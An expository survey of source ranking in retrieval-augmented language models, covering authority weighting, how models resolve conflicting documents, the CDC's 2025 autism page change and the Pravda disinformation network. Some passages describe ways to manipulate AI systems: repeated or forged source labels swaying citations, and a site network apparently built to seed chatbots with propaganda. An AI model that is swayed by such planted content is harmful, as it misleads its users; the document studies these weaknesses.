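Under this formula, an authoritative document gets credit even if it has almost nothing to do with the question. If *w* is 0.4, an official page with a relevance of 0.10 and an authority of 1.0 scores 0.46, so it ranks above a blog with a relevance of 0.35 and an authority of 0.6, which scores 0.45. Multiplying the two values would put the blog first, by 0.21 to 0.10.

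In *RAVE*, Li and Zubiaga (2025) chose that weight of 0.4 by trying several values on a separate set of examples. Their system decides whether a statement, such as a tweet about Covid, makes a checkable claim, rather than answering questions. It gives GPT-4o three search snippets as context. On F1, a score that balances missed claims against false alarms, the system got 83.9 using relevance scores alone, 85.3 using credibility alone and 85.7 using both. These differences are small, and taking the search engine's top three results also scored 85.7.

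*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, by Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), provides a better test of the weight. (This is a different Lu from the one behind the medical systems described earlier.) Their system, dRAG, learns how reliable each source is from whether its documents lead to correct answers. They built six artificial sources from Wikipedia articles and corrupted the answers in them to different degrees, from not at all to completely.

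A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 30.6% of questions correctly when the system ignored reliability, and 44.2% when all the sources were clean. Accuracy rose towards 44.2% as the weight on reliability increased from 0.1 to 0.5, but fell to about 34% at a weight of 1.0, where reliability alone decided the final order. Accuracy probably stayed above 30.6% because the system picked each source's three closest documents before it applied the weight.

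### Filtering before the model answers

A filter is the extreme case of multiplication, with priors of 1 for sources the system keeps and 0 for the rest. Yao and colleagues tested one in RAGAuth, the experiment with 120 yes/no questions described earlier. Besides filtering by relevance, they tried a "utility" filter, in which the model drafts an answer and then scores each page on how useful it is for answering the question. This is how often the models were right with all ten pages and with only the top-scoring page:

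| Model | All ten pages | Relevance | Utility | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 48% | 52% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 52% | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 63% | 65% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 38% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 43% | 52% | 63% |

For Qwen3-14B, the authority filter raised the number of correct answers from 70 to 92, a large gain of 19 percentage points. But the deliberate mixture of sites favoured the filter, and the models had a lot of room to improve because they did barely better than guessing when given all ten pages. A system that already answered 90% of questions correctly could gain at most 10 points.

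The advantage over relevance filtering was also much smaller for the largest model (7 points) than for Qwen3-14B (25 points). Larger models may be better at spotting pages that are on topic but wrong, although one model is weak evidence for that. The researchers also tried keeping three or five pages. Three of the five models scored exactly the same with three pages as with five under every filter, which is strange and makes that part of the experiment hard to trust.

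Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Trust Reports*, built a filter that uses both authority and relevance, a combination Yao and colleagues didn't test. They built it for TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, as part of software that writes reports on how trustworthy news articles are. The software ranks documents by relevance, has a language model check the top 100, and keeps the first three that are both relevant and from a site with a trust score of at least 0.7. If too few qualify, it uses the relevant documents it has.

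Checking relevance first prevents the system from citing a respected site that doesn't address the question. However, the system gives a zero to any site missing from its list of trust scores, so the filter would probably exclude a town council's website. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon made a similar but milder choice by rating unknown sources below user-generated ones. Ratings cover a minority of the web, so a rule for unrated sites may affect more documents than the ratings do. Alwasiak and colleagues entered only one version of their system, so their official scores don't show what the filter contributed.

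A curated collection limits a search to sources the developer has chosen in advance, which can leave more questions unanswered. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* tested this for an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive of expert articles and once from the open web. Reviewers with a background in EU affairs judged that it addressed 48.5% of the questions using the archive and 91.5% using the web. When the archive lacked the necessary information, Gemini's answer usually indicated this.

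Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive ready to publish after minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. They also objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers saw both answers, the web answered 82 that the archive did not, and the archive answered 8 that the web did not. The archive dates from 2011–2013, so some of its gaps come from its age and not from the vetting. Searching the archive first and turning to the web only when the archive has no answer would probably keep most of the archive's quality and the web's coverage, but the researchers didn't try it.

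### Breaking ties

A more cautious design uses authority only when two documents are about equally relevant. If the system treats similarity scores within 0.05 of each other as tied, the blog at 0.80 still ranks above an official page at 0.70, but below one at 0.77.

Using authority to break near-ties in relevance can produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose a statute has a similarity score of 0.70, a handbook 0.74 and a blog 0.78, and a gap of 0.04 counts as a tie but 0.08 does not. The statute beats the handbook on authority and the handbook beats the blog on authority, but the blog beats the statute on similarity. The usual fix is to sort documents into similarity bands, such as 0.70 to 0.75, and compare authority only within a band. This gives a consistent order, but the cutoffs are arbitrary because documents at 0.749 and 0.751 fall into different bands.

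Using authority to break ties works well for copies of the same text. An official judgment and a copy on another site have nearly the same wording, so they are about equally similar to the question, and the system can choose the official one without losing relevance. Tie-breaking does little about a page written to match the question closely, since that page won't be in a tie.

### Ordering the documents in the prompt

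LawCompass, a research assistant for Chinese law, ranks sources by authority and uses relevance to break ties (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, *LawCompass*, 2026). It searches 220,000 statutory provisions and 100,000 court cases by keyword and by meaning. It then sorts the statutes it finds by their place in the legal hierarchy, and the cases by how much weight they carry as references for similar cases. Documents at the same level stay in the order in which the search returned them. LawCompass then prompts the language model to present and cite higher-ranking material first.

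The system first filters sources by relevance, so a statute on an unrelated subject shouldn't reach the sorting step. It then sorts the shortlist by authority, so a national law loosely related to the question will come before a local regulation that answers it.

Cheng and colleagues tested retrieval with 20 questions, and two annotators with legal backgrounds judged the top five passages for each. Precision was 76% when the system searched with the user's own words, 75% with a rewritten version of the question and 79% with both. The test compared ways of searching, so it doesn't show whether sorting by authority helps. In a separate user study, participants without legal training rated their trust in the evidence at 4.5 out of 5, while those with legal training rated it at 3.8. Lay users' trust is therefore a poor sign that the ranking works.

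The published example, on compensation for dismissal, shows the limits of ordering sources by rank. All the cases the system found were of the lowest rank, "ordinary cases", so ordering them by rank made no difference. The opening summary also cites two web pages to explain the cap on payments to high earners, although that cap is in the national Labor Contract Law.

The Icelandic study measured how far a prompt can steer a model's choice of sources. Its web search prompt included a list of trusted sites to prefer. On the same questions, adding the list raised the share of Gemini 3 Pro's citations that went to those sites from 12% to only 21%. Models may follow such instructions more easily when choosing among documents already in the prompt, as in LawCompass, than when choosing which sites to search.

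### Court weights in Legal-R1

Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, take a gentler approach to Chinese criminal cases. Their system scores each case with a weighted sum of relevance and the authority of the court that decided it:

| Court | Authority score | Cases in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| High people's courts | 1.1 | 195 |
| Intermediate people's courts | 1.05 | 3,731 |
| Primary people's courts and other local tribunals | 1.0 | 49,351 |

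It then subtracts a penalty from cases whose sentences are similar to those of cases it has already chosen, so that the model receives a range of outcomes.

Pang and colleagues call the court scores "a lightweight prior rather than a hard filter", and say that lower-court cases can still win on relevance. The prior's strength depends on its weight and on how the system normalises the scores. Suppose relevance counts for 60% and authority for 40%. If the system uses the raw court scores, a high court's case outranks a local court's only when its relevance is no more than 0.07 lower. If the system first rescales the court scores to run from 0 to 1, the high court's case wins even when its relevance is 0.6 lower. A table of authority scores is therefore of little use for predicting a system's rankings without the rest of the formula.

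The authority prior may also rarely affect the ranking. Local courts decided 93% of the cases, so many shortlists will contain only local cases with the same authority score.

The tests of Legal-R1 don't isolate the effect of the court scores, which could be positive, negative or zero. Reranking, which includes several components besides the court scores, raised the trained system's average on two Chinese legal benchmarks from 59.6 to 60.3 but lowered the untrained model's average from 55.9 to 54.7.

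### When a general official page displaces the specific answer

The main drawback of all these methods is that a broad official page can outrank the document that answers the question. Suppose the driver now asks how to contest a speeding ticket. The legislature's page on speeding has a similarity of 0.60 because it lists offences and fines, while a traffic lawyer's blog that explains the procedure has 0.84. Multiplying by priors of 1.0 and 0.6 gives the official page 0.60 and the blog 0.50, so the official page ranks first and the driver learns what the fine is but not how to challenge it.

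The blog should rank higher here, so by the condition derived earlier, the ratio of the priors has to be below 0.84 / 0.60, or 1.40. The official page should rank higher on the speed limit question, so the ratio also has to be above 1.14. A ratio of 1.25 gets both questions right. A developer could look for a ratio that works for every question in a larger sample. If there isn't one, the prior has to vary with the type of question.

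The dRAG experiments show this trade-off. In the test described above, every source held a version of the same documents, so favouring the most reliable source lost little relevance. With one method of scoring the sources, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 42.7%. The researchers then divided the documents among the six sources, so the most reliable one often didn't have the answer. Accuracy rose only from 28.7% to 30.6%, even though they cut the weight on reliability from 0.5 to 0.2 for this test. Lu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the system promoting irrelevant documents from reliable sources. Most real collections are like the second test, since a health ministry, a hospital and a patient forum don't publish the same pages.

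RAGAuth couldn't detect this problem because every page in it came from a search on the question. The problem is probably worst in fields such as law, where a higher source often delegates the details to a lower one.

One safeguard is to count authority only for documents that meet a minimum relevance, as Alwasiak and colleagues did. Another is to reserve a place in the prompt for the most relevant document, whatever its source, and fill the rest by authority. The model would then see both the lawyer's blog and the official traffic code, and could use the blog for the procedure and the code for the fine. The reserved place will occasionally go to a page that matches the question perfectly but is wrong, so the model has to be able to tell which source to believe.

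## How a language model chooses between sources that conflict

When passages in the prompt disagree and the prompt names their sources, language models tend to favour official and well-known sources. But they often choose a claim that appears twice over one from a better source, and they also tend to accept what the user has told them. All the main experiments on this used models from 2025 or earlier.

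### Earlier work on conflicting information

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when retrieved documents give incompatible answers. They first studied a related problem, in which a document contradicts what the model learned in training. According to *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models relied on their training, and Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that models relied more on the documents when given several passages instead of one.

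By 2024, Xie and colleagues and Jin and colleagues had shown that models tend to give the answer that most passages support. In the same year, Ruotong Pan and colleagues trained models to take a source's credibility into account as they write, but that method doesn't show which sources a model favors without such training.

### Invented people and invented publishers

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests how 13 open language models choose between conflicting sources. The models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each of the 7,440 conflicts built for the study consists of two tables about the same fictional person, building, event or other thing, identical except for one value. In one pair, the first table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the second gives it as 14 August 1987. The prompt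 labels each table with a source, then asks for her date of birth and offers the two dates as options A and B.

The sources are also fictional and come in four types: government agencies ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers ("Melvidra News Press"), named individuals ("Matthew Chen") and social media users ("@GrantedMortal7505").

The people and newspapers in the test are invented, which rules out two other explanations for a model's choice. A model can't remember Sarah Kim's birthday, so it has to use the tables. It also can't have learned anything about the Melvidra News Press, so its answer depends only on how it treats newspapers in general, not on what it has learned about a real paper's politics and readers. The researchers checked that the altered values were as believable as the originals. When the tables had no source labels, the models picked the altered value between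 48.7% and 53.6% of the time.

The researchers didn't ask the models to write answers. They read off the probability that each model gave to "A" and to "B" as its next word, and scaled the two so that they add up to 1:

P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

They did this once without source labels and once with them. The model's source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

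Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when the table with that date comes from the civil registry and the other from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is just that increase of 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the conflicts, and showed each pair of tables in both orders because many models strongly favour either the first or the second table shown.

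### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one labelled "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users at the bottom. The models' rankings were similar, with an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 means identical.

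Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Personal details mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people and women, although Schuster and colleagues cite studies in which human readers find men more credible.

Putting government first was sensible in this test, partly because the researchers wrote agency names to suit each subject, while the newspapers were general ones. Facts about people came from a civil registry, for example, which is close to being the body that establishes an official date of birth. The test doesn't show whether a model would trust a government agency less on a subject outside its area. An individual can also rightly outrank an institution. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible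 on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

In another version, models could choose a third option, "Can't be answered". That is the only defensible answer when two equally plausible tables have no sources, but eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. The highest probability was 59%, from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most models therefore pick a side without grounds, and a reader who sees only the final answer can't tell. Adding this option didn't change how 11 of the models ranked sources.

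The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference went the same way as the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, it went the opposite way. A developer who asks a model to score sources for authority, as in some of the methods described earlier, may therefore get a ranking that the same model doesn't follow when it answers questions.

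### Repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then tested what happens when the less credible claim appears more than once. They set a government agency against social media users, the sources that models had favoured most and least, in three ways:

| What supports the social media claim | Average change in preference | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
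| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The first two prompts contain the same information, with two users making one claim and an agency making another. Printing the users' table twice shifted the models' preference by about 28 points more than listing both users' names above one copy, so the models were not just counting sources. In the third prompt, one source's table appears twice, and every model still switched to that source's claim.

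Repeating a table with no source also led models to prefer it over a table with a named source. The effect was strongest when neither table had a source, so source labels reduce it somewhat.

People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, even if it is false. The practical danger for a search system is duplicates. Suppose the driver's question about the speed limit brings up the traffic code, the driving school's outdated blog post and another site's copy of that post. Naming each passage's publisher in the prompt would count in the traffic code's favor, but the old limit of 60 would still appear twice. Networks that publish the same false claim on many sites, which a later section covers, can exploit this deliberately.

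### Why an instruction wasn't enough

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to be swayed by repetition. The researchers instructed it to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility before choosing, and ended the instruction with "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice".

The instruction moved the models back towards the more credible source. It helped more when the same user's table appeared twice than when two different users agreed, which is reasonable because a second user adds at least some evidence. In most cases, the models still didn't return to their original ranking.

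A developer could instead remove duplicates before the model sees them. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that this would solve the problem in their setting, where the repeated tables are identical. Duplicates are harder to detect on real web pages, where a copied claim may be reworded.

### Training against repetition

The researchers' own remedy is further training. They took a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and made two copies. One, the teacher, stays as it was. The other, the student, learns to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher answers the same prompt without the repetition. Training lowers this quantity, the loss:

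loss = λ × D(teacher on single, student on single) + (1 − λ) × D(teacher on single, student on repeated)

"Single" is the prompt with each table shown once, and "repeated" is the same prompt with one table shown twice. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The first part keeps the student from changing its answers to ordinary prompts, and the second penalises it for reacting to repetition. The researchers set *λ* to 0.2, which gives the second part four times the weight of the first.

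Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 80%. The student gives it 75% on the same prompt, but 50% when the rival table appears twice. The two divergences are about 0.007 and 0.193, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.007 + 0.8 × 0.193, or about 0.16. Nearly all of the loss comes from the prompt with the repeated table, so training mainly pushes the student's 50% up towards 80%. The researchers finished with 200 training steps on only the first term of the loss, to preserve more of the original preferences.

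They trained on 1,500 conflicts with newspapers and individuals as the sources, then tested the student on new conflicts with government agencies and social media users. For these tests they also added a prompt telling the model to consider the credibility of its sources. The results are averages over seven training runs:

| Test | Effect of repetition before | Effect of repetition after | Preference for government before | Preference for government after |
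|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79% in the first test and 78% in the second, and the improvement carried over to types of source absent from the student's training. But the result comes from one small model, and the figures combine the effects of training and the prompt. The method also preserves the teacher's ranking of sources. This teacher barely distinguished a government agency from an anonymous account, with a preference of 3.4 points, and this kind of training isn't designed to correct that.

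The study tested only models from 2024 and early 2025, on English tables with two equally plausible values. Its ranking of sources is probably a fair guide to what models like these do by default. But the models had to pick an option at once, without reasoning step by step or writing an answer. A model that reasons first might notice that two tables are identical, or might wrongly conclude that they are independent sources. The size of the repetition effect in current reasoning models is unknown.

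### When the user contradicts the documents

The user can also be a source. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that Jobs became CEO of OpenAI at a young age, then asks who runs the company. The retrieved text names Sam Altman, but the model answers "Jobs".

To test this, the researchers took questions based on Wikipedia articles, each with a passage containing the answer. They made a second version of each passage with a wrong answer of the same kind, such as a different person's name, and had a language model reword the rest. They put one version in the prompt as retrieved text and the other in the user's message, then swapped them so that the wrong answer came sometimes from the database and sometimes from the user.

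All six models, including ChatGPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, were more likely to give the wrong answer when it came from the user, up to three times as likely in the most extreme cases. Changing the order of the passages made no significant difference. A later model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, showed the same tendency. The effect was strongest for numbers, which give the model few clues that they are wrong. If a passage places pyramids and deserts in New York, the model can detect the error, but a wrong year usually looks as plausible as the right one.

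Li and colleagues call this authority bias and attribute it to undue trust in humans. But in their prompt, the user asks the model to read "the following paragraphs" and answer a question, and the paragraphs are the user's own. A model that answers from them may just be doing what the user asked. The experiment doesn't show that the models rate people as more reliable, but it does show that a false statement in a question can displace a correct document, which is a real problem for a search tool.

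Asking the models to judge the passages first didn't solve the problem. When told which of the two passages came from the user and asked to choose the more trustworthy one, five of them were right 49% to 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Mistral was right 74% of the time when it didn't know the sources and 58% when it did. Given only the correct passage, the same models answered 88% to 94% of questions correctly, so they could understand the passages but couldn't reliably tell which one was correct.

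The researchers checked the facts outside the model. Their system finds sentences that contradict each other, breaks them into single facts, searches Google for each one, and scores each fact by where the results come from and how well they match it. The model then receives the scores along with the question. This reduced the bias more than extra training or step-by-step prompting did, but it required more searches. The method also still depends on how sources are ranked, since the scores are only as good as the sources the search finds.

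### The pull of an outlet's name

Models have learned a good deal about real publishers, and this affects what they cite. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 pairs of American news articles from 2024. Each pair covers one event, with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, as rated by the website AllSides. Five models answered a question about each event and cited the articles they used. The researchers then calculated a citation preference index:

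CPI = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

All five models cited the left-leaning articles more, with scores from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o scored 9.2. Dai and colleagues say a score of 10.64 means a model is 10.64% more likely to cite left-leaning sources, but it means about 55 left citations for every 45 right ones, or 24% more. Six conventional retrieval methods scored between −2.8 and 1.6 on the same articles, so the tilt arises when the model writes the answer rather than during the search.

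Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the bias, and swapping the names between the two articles almost reversed it. The models were reacting to the name much more than to the text. GPT-4o identified an outlet's leaning from its name 99.8% of the time, but an article's leaning from its text only 63.6% of the time.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found much the same with 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, and 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose one of three articles, with left, centre and right viewpoints. Models chose the right-leaning articles more often when the researchers put the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets on them. In both studies, larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones from the same family.

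Both studies sort outlets by political leaning, not factual record, so neither proves that the models are politically biased in the usual sense. Part of the tilt could be a preference for outlets with a better reputation for accuracy. An article's source label is also easy to forge, and Dai and colleagues warn that publishers could gain citations by putting a favoured outlet's name on other content. They argue that removing names would be worse, because names help a model tell established journalism from unverified sites.

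Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences among sources usually fit the subject. They asked models to choose between research papers that were identical except for the journal or conference named. Models picked a paper labelled *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. This is close to Wilson's idea that authority holds within a sphere, and better than giving a site one score for every subject. The effect was weaker for news outlets, which cover most subjects.

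Less sensibly, models treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" as different levels of prestige, though the phrases mean the same thing. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A retrieval system that labels some passages with web addresses and others with names could therefore change which source the model chooses.

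These preferences are harder to see in commercial products because some publishers block AI companies. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to BBC articles, GPT-5 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet none. The gap probably reflects legal and technical access as much as retrieval ability, since the BBC has threatened legal action against firms that copy its articles without permission.

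*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that AI search systems' news citations went mostly to a small number of well-established outlets. High-quality outlets received 96.2% of citations from OpenAI's models, 92.2% from Google's and 89.7% from Perplexity's. Users preferred longer answers, but their preferences were not significantly related to the share of news citations or the kind of outlet cited. If developers train models on these preferences, the training will do little to reward better sources.

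### Which instructions work

Telling models to be fair didn't work in either news study. When Dai and colleagues asked for answers and citations that were "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes", the left-leaning tilt grew in nearly all cases. It also grew when they told the models to analyse each article's possible bias first. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for some sources, and sometimes strengthened it.

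Instructions to favour something specific worked better. In another test by Khan and colleagues, models chose between Amazon sellers of the same product. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48.4% without guidance. When told to prioritise delivery time, it picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

A model can read price and delivery time as numbers in the prompt, but when told to be "unbiased" it has to infer what it has been doing wrong. This suggests that a search tool would probably do better with "use the statute for the speed limit, and the blog only for procedure" than with "weigh your sources fairly". None of these studies tested that kind of instruction on conflicting documents.

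### What Anthropic tells Claude about sources

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. It classes search results, documents and the output of other software as "conversational inputs", which Claude should evaluate with good judgement. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism" towards low-quality or unreliable websites. The passage gives no criteria for recognising such websites.

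Claude should treat instructions in any of these inputs as information, not as commands. In the terms used earlier, a web page can be a theoretical authority for Claude but not a practical one. A document that a user shares is in the same class as a search result, so the user's authority covers their requests but doesn't make the text they paste true. The models tested by Li and colleagues failed to make this distinction.

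The constitution's main writers, Askell and Carlsmith, also want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where this conflicts with "the positions of official scientific or government bodies". That rules out always ranking government sources first. Putting the evidence above an official position makes sense for facts that the body only reports, such as side-effect rates, but not for facts that it creates, such as a speed limit, and the quoted sentence doesn't distinguish between the two.

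Claude's constitution (Askell and Carlsmith) says Anthropic might give Claude more specific guidelines on some subjects, including how to weight search results by reliability. It also says Anthropic may publish some guidelines and use others mainly in training, without broad publication. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the constitution whether Anthropic has written a guideline on search results, or how such a guideline would rank a ministry against a newspaper.

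Anthropic also publishes the core system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, covers what was then the company's most advanced generally available model. Two of its rules settle conflicts between sources. Claude may reproduce song lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date "rather than the person's say-so". When a user needs help with an eating disorder, Claude should give the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders and not that of NEDA, another organisation, whose line no longer works.

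Rules like the helpline one are reliable because a person has already checked the answer, but they can't cover every outdated page on the web. Anthropic leaves some of the remaining checking to users. Its help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* warns that an answer's quality depends on its sources and advises users to check the original websites.

It is unclear how closely Claude follows this guidance. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' behaviour may not always match the constitution, and none of the four experiments on conflicting sources described here included a Claude model.

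## When the ranking favours the wrong source

Ranking by authority gives wrong answers when a trusted source is mistaken, when an unreliable source looks trustworthy, or when the person who knows the answer has no recognised authority. Since November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has presented a link between vaccines and autism as an open question, against the evidence. Chatbots have cited Russian propaganda sites, mostly on subjects that few other sites cover. There is much less evidence on how often rankings exclude people who are right.

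### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Almost any ranking of health sources would put the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) near the top. In 2024, its page *Autism and Vaccines* said that researchers had found no link between any vaccine ingredient and autism. The CDC rewrote the page on 19 November 2025. In the current version, the agency describes the denial of any link as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has yet to exclude one. It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

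The CDC's page on autism and vaccines still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", now with an asterisk. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had promised a senator whose support he needed that he would not remove the statement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the agency had changed the page again by July 2026 but still called the claim not evidence-based. A system that splits pages into passages could retrieve the heading for one user and the text below it for another, and cite the same official page for opposite answers.

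The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, bases the change on the Data Quality Act, a law that requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. Its best argument is that official reviews in 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little research on the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine to accept or reject a link with autism. HHS concedes that reviewers found strong evidence of no association for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, but discounts it because the studies were observational and some came from countries with different vaccination schedules.

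The reviews are real, but they don't justify the new wording. Finding too little research on one vaccine is not a reason to suspect it. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so by this standard the CDC could never call anything harmless. But a large study can show that any effect would have to be small. In a Danish study described by KEYT (2025), researchers followed more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. Children who had the MMR vaccine were not significantly more likely to be diagnosed, even if they had an autistic sibling. With that many cases, even a fairly modest increase would probably have shown up. The CDC left the study out of its discussion of MMR.

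The claim that authorities ignored studies also conflicts with the rest of the page, where HHS describes how reviewers in 2012 considered a study that linked the diphtheria vaccine to autism and discounted it because it had no unvaccinated comparison group.

Medical bodies objected at once. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. Groups representing doctors, public health workers and autistic people called the claimed link disproven in a joint *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). HHS had promised its own research into possible causes. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that this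 work had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

Allen (2025), in *What to Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism*, reports that Kennedy ordered the change himself and that nobody consulted the CDC's specialists in developmental disability. This is a case of institutional capture, in which an outside interest gains control of what a body publishes under its existing name and web address. HHS makes the opposite accusation. When pediatricians criticised its vaccine schedule, a spokesperson replied that the department had rid the CDC's advice of corporate influence, according to Axios' *Doctors offer rival childhood vaccine schedule to Trump administration's* (2026). A retrieval system can't tell which side is captured by comparing accusations, but it can check whether new research prompted the change. None of the studies HHS cites shows that vaccines cause autism.

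### What models do when a trusted source is wrong

Nobody seems to have published a test of how AI systems answered questions about vaccines and autism before and after the change. The nearest evidence is in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which measured assistants' positions on vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). GPT averaged 9.80 and Claude 8.44 when the conversation didn't include the user's views. Neither refused to answer or moved much towards the views of users who were sceptical of vaccines. A single model, GPT-5.5, scored all the answers, so the gap between the two assistants may come from the judge. The study has no scores from before November 2025, so it can't show whether the CDC's page had any effect, but the assistants were clearly not repeating it wholesale.

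In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a note in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. Seven of the models then abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct answers, and did so more often when the note sounded more authoritative. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical problems. The models became less accurate, and more confident in their mistakes, when the person endorsing a wrong answer had more expertise.

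*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, and found that attributing a plainly false claim to the World Health Organization moved all four towards agreeing with it, by one to two points on the study's scale. When the claim was sweeping and absolute, the same attribution moved them away from it.

Models are trained on decades of vaccine research, which probably protects them from being misled by one altered page. They would have less protection if an agency quietly changed its advice on a little-studied chemical.

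Kumar and Chopra reduced the problem by altering the models' internal activity. In four of five families of open models, this cut agreement with wrong sources by tens of percentage points, with no detectable loss on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Those tests don't measure whether the altered models still agree with verified sources that are right, which a search tool would also need.

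### Following the office or the evidence

A system should follow an official body on facts that the body itself creates. In January 2026 the CDC cut its routine childhood vaccine recommendations from 18 diseases to 11. If a parent asks what the CDC recommends, its website is the authority, whatever doctors think of the decision.

If the parent asks which vaccines her child should have, a rule that ranks government sources first doesn't produce an answer, because federal and state agencies disagree. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule that month, its first break with the CDC in 30 years. *Pediatric group breaks with CDC's revised vaccine schedule* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that at least 28 state health departments have said they will follow the Academy's schedule instead of the CDC's. WBUR (2025) reports that Massachusetts officials have been going through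 their own website "page by page, link by link".

No office can decide whether vaccines cause autism, so a system should answer from the evidence. The best objection is that this lets an AI company choose which parts of a government to believe, while an official ranking is at least predictable and voters can replace the officials. But the system can use systematic reviews and the health agencies of other countries instead of its developer's opinion. Deferring to officials can also do harm. A study in *Science* of 2,989 US adults found that the CDC's new wording could discourage people from vaccinating, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

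The answer should still mention the conflict. Some people online took the CDC's change as proof that officials had been lying before, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty*, and a reader who finds the page after an AI system has left it out may draw a similar conclusion about the system. But the answer shouldn't treat a settled question as open. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classes this as a failure, giving the example of a user who has read that vaccines cause autism, asks for the mechanism, and is told that the science is "complex and still debated". A good answer would begin with the finding that vaccines don't cause autism, then explain that the CDC's website has disputed this since November 2025 and why that doesn't change the conclusion.

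### The Pravda network

A source can also look more authoritative than it is because many other sites seem to confirm it. The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). About 40 have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine, which makes them look like local news. Researchers suspect the network is aimed at AI systems, since so few people read it.

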